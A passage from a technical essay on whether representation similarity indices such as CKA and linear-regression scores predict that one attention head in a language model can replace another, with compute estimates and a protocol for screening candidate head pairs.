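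The imitation result comes from a replacement test with a very flexible substitute. It suggests that those tasks need little of what the stack computes. It does not suggest that the layers duplicate one another, because a small network can learn to produce the outputs that one task needs even if every original layer does something different.

Layer results also don't carry over to heads for a structural reason. When we delete a layer from a residual network, its input replaces its output. High similarity between the residual stream before and after the layer is therefore directly relevant to the effect of deleting it, because it means the layer changed little. When we delete a head, nothing replaces its output. Another head with a similar output still writes only its own contribution, in its own directions, unless someone edits the weights.

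Layer similarity can also mislead, because a few outlying inputs or accumulation in the residual stream can make layers look similar even when none is redundant.

### Changing CKA without changing behaviour

Davari and colleagues tested the link between CKA and function by trying to change CKA while keeping a network's behaviour almost fixed. They took image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and continued training them with a two-part loss. One part kept the network's predictions close to the original ones, and the other pushed the table of CKA scores between its layers towards a target table they had chosen. The CKA tables changed substantially, while accuracy stayed almost the same.

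So two networks can have very different patterns of CKA and nearly the same input-output behaviour. A researcher who inferred from the first table that certain layers were redundant could have inferred the opposite from the second, even though the two networks make almost the same predictions. However, the networks were changed on purpose, and there is no reason to expect ordinary training to produce such cases. The experiment shows that CKA doesn't determine function, but not how closely the two are related in practice.

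*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025) addresses that question more broadly, with six tests of 24 similarity measures on 14 network architectures and seven datasets from vision, language and graphs. Two tests check whether networks with less similar representations also differ more in accuracy or in their individual predictions. The other four use networks whose relationship is known by design, for instance because some were trained on random labels or learned to rely on a shortcut. No measure did best in every domain, just as the best index changed with the task in the smaller tests by Ding and colleagues.

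These benchmarks compare whole representations between networks, so they don't test which index best predicts whether one head can replace another. Their results do suggest that it is risky to choose an index for heads just because it did well on layers or images.

### Using an index to choose candidates

A similarity index can be useful without proving that two heads are redundant, as long as it ranks good candidates near the top. Researchers can then run the more demanding replacement test on only a few pairs.

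How much computation screening saves depends on the model. GPT-2 small has 11,088 ordered pairs in which the source is in the same layer as the target or an earlier one. Testing one pair on 100,000 tokens takes about $2.5\times 10^{13}$ operations, so testing every pair takes about $3\times 10^{17}$. At $10^{14}$ operations per second, which a modern data-centre chip can sustain, that is roughly 45 minutes. A model with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers of 32 heads has about 540,000 such pairs, and the same calculation gives 100 days, so screening is necessary only for the larger model.

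When screening is necessary, the linear-regression score $R^2_{\mathrm{LR}}$, computed on held-out documents, should usually predict the outcome of the replacement test better than CKA. It takes about as much computation, accounts for which head replaces which, and directly measures how well the map used in the test fits. It still ignores that the loss is more sensitive to some directions in the output than others, so it can fail for the same reason as in the example with a score of 0.17. Comparing weights, as the Projection Kernel does, requires no text and could narrow the list further. Calibrating a score against chance helps discard unrelated pairs but doesn't show which of the remaining pairs contain heads that can replace each other.

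Whether a given index ranks candidates well is itself easy to test:

1. Score all eligible pairs with each index under consideration.
2. Draw 50 pairs from the top 1% for each index, 50 at random, and 50 from the bottom half.
3. Run the replacement test on all of them, including mean ablation and random sources.
4. For each index, compare the proportion of pairs that succeed in the three groups, and compute the rank correlation between the index and the replacement score among the random pairs.

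The pairs from the bottom half show how many replaceable heads the index would miss. The random pairs give the success rate without any screening. If the top pairs succeed no more often than the random pairs, the index isn't saving any work. The results of Jin and colleagues suggest this could happen after retraining.
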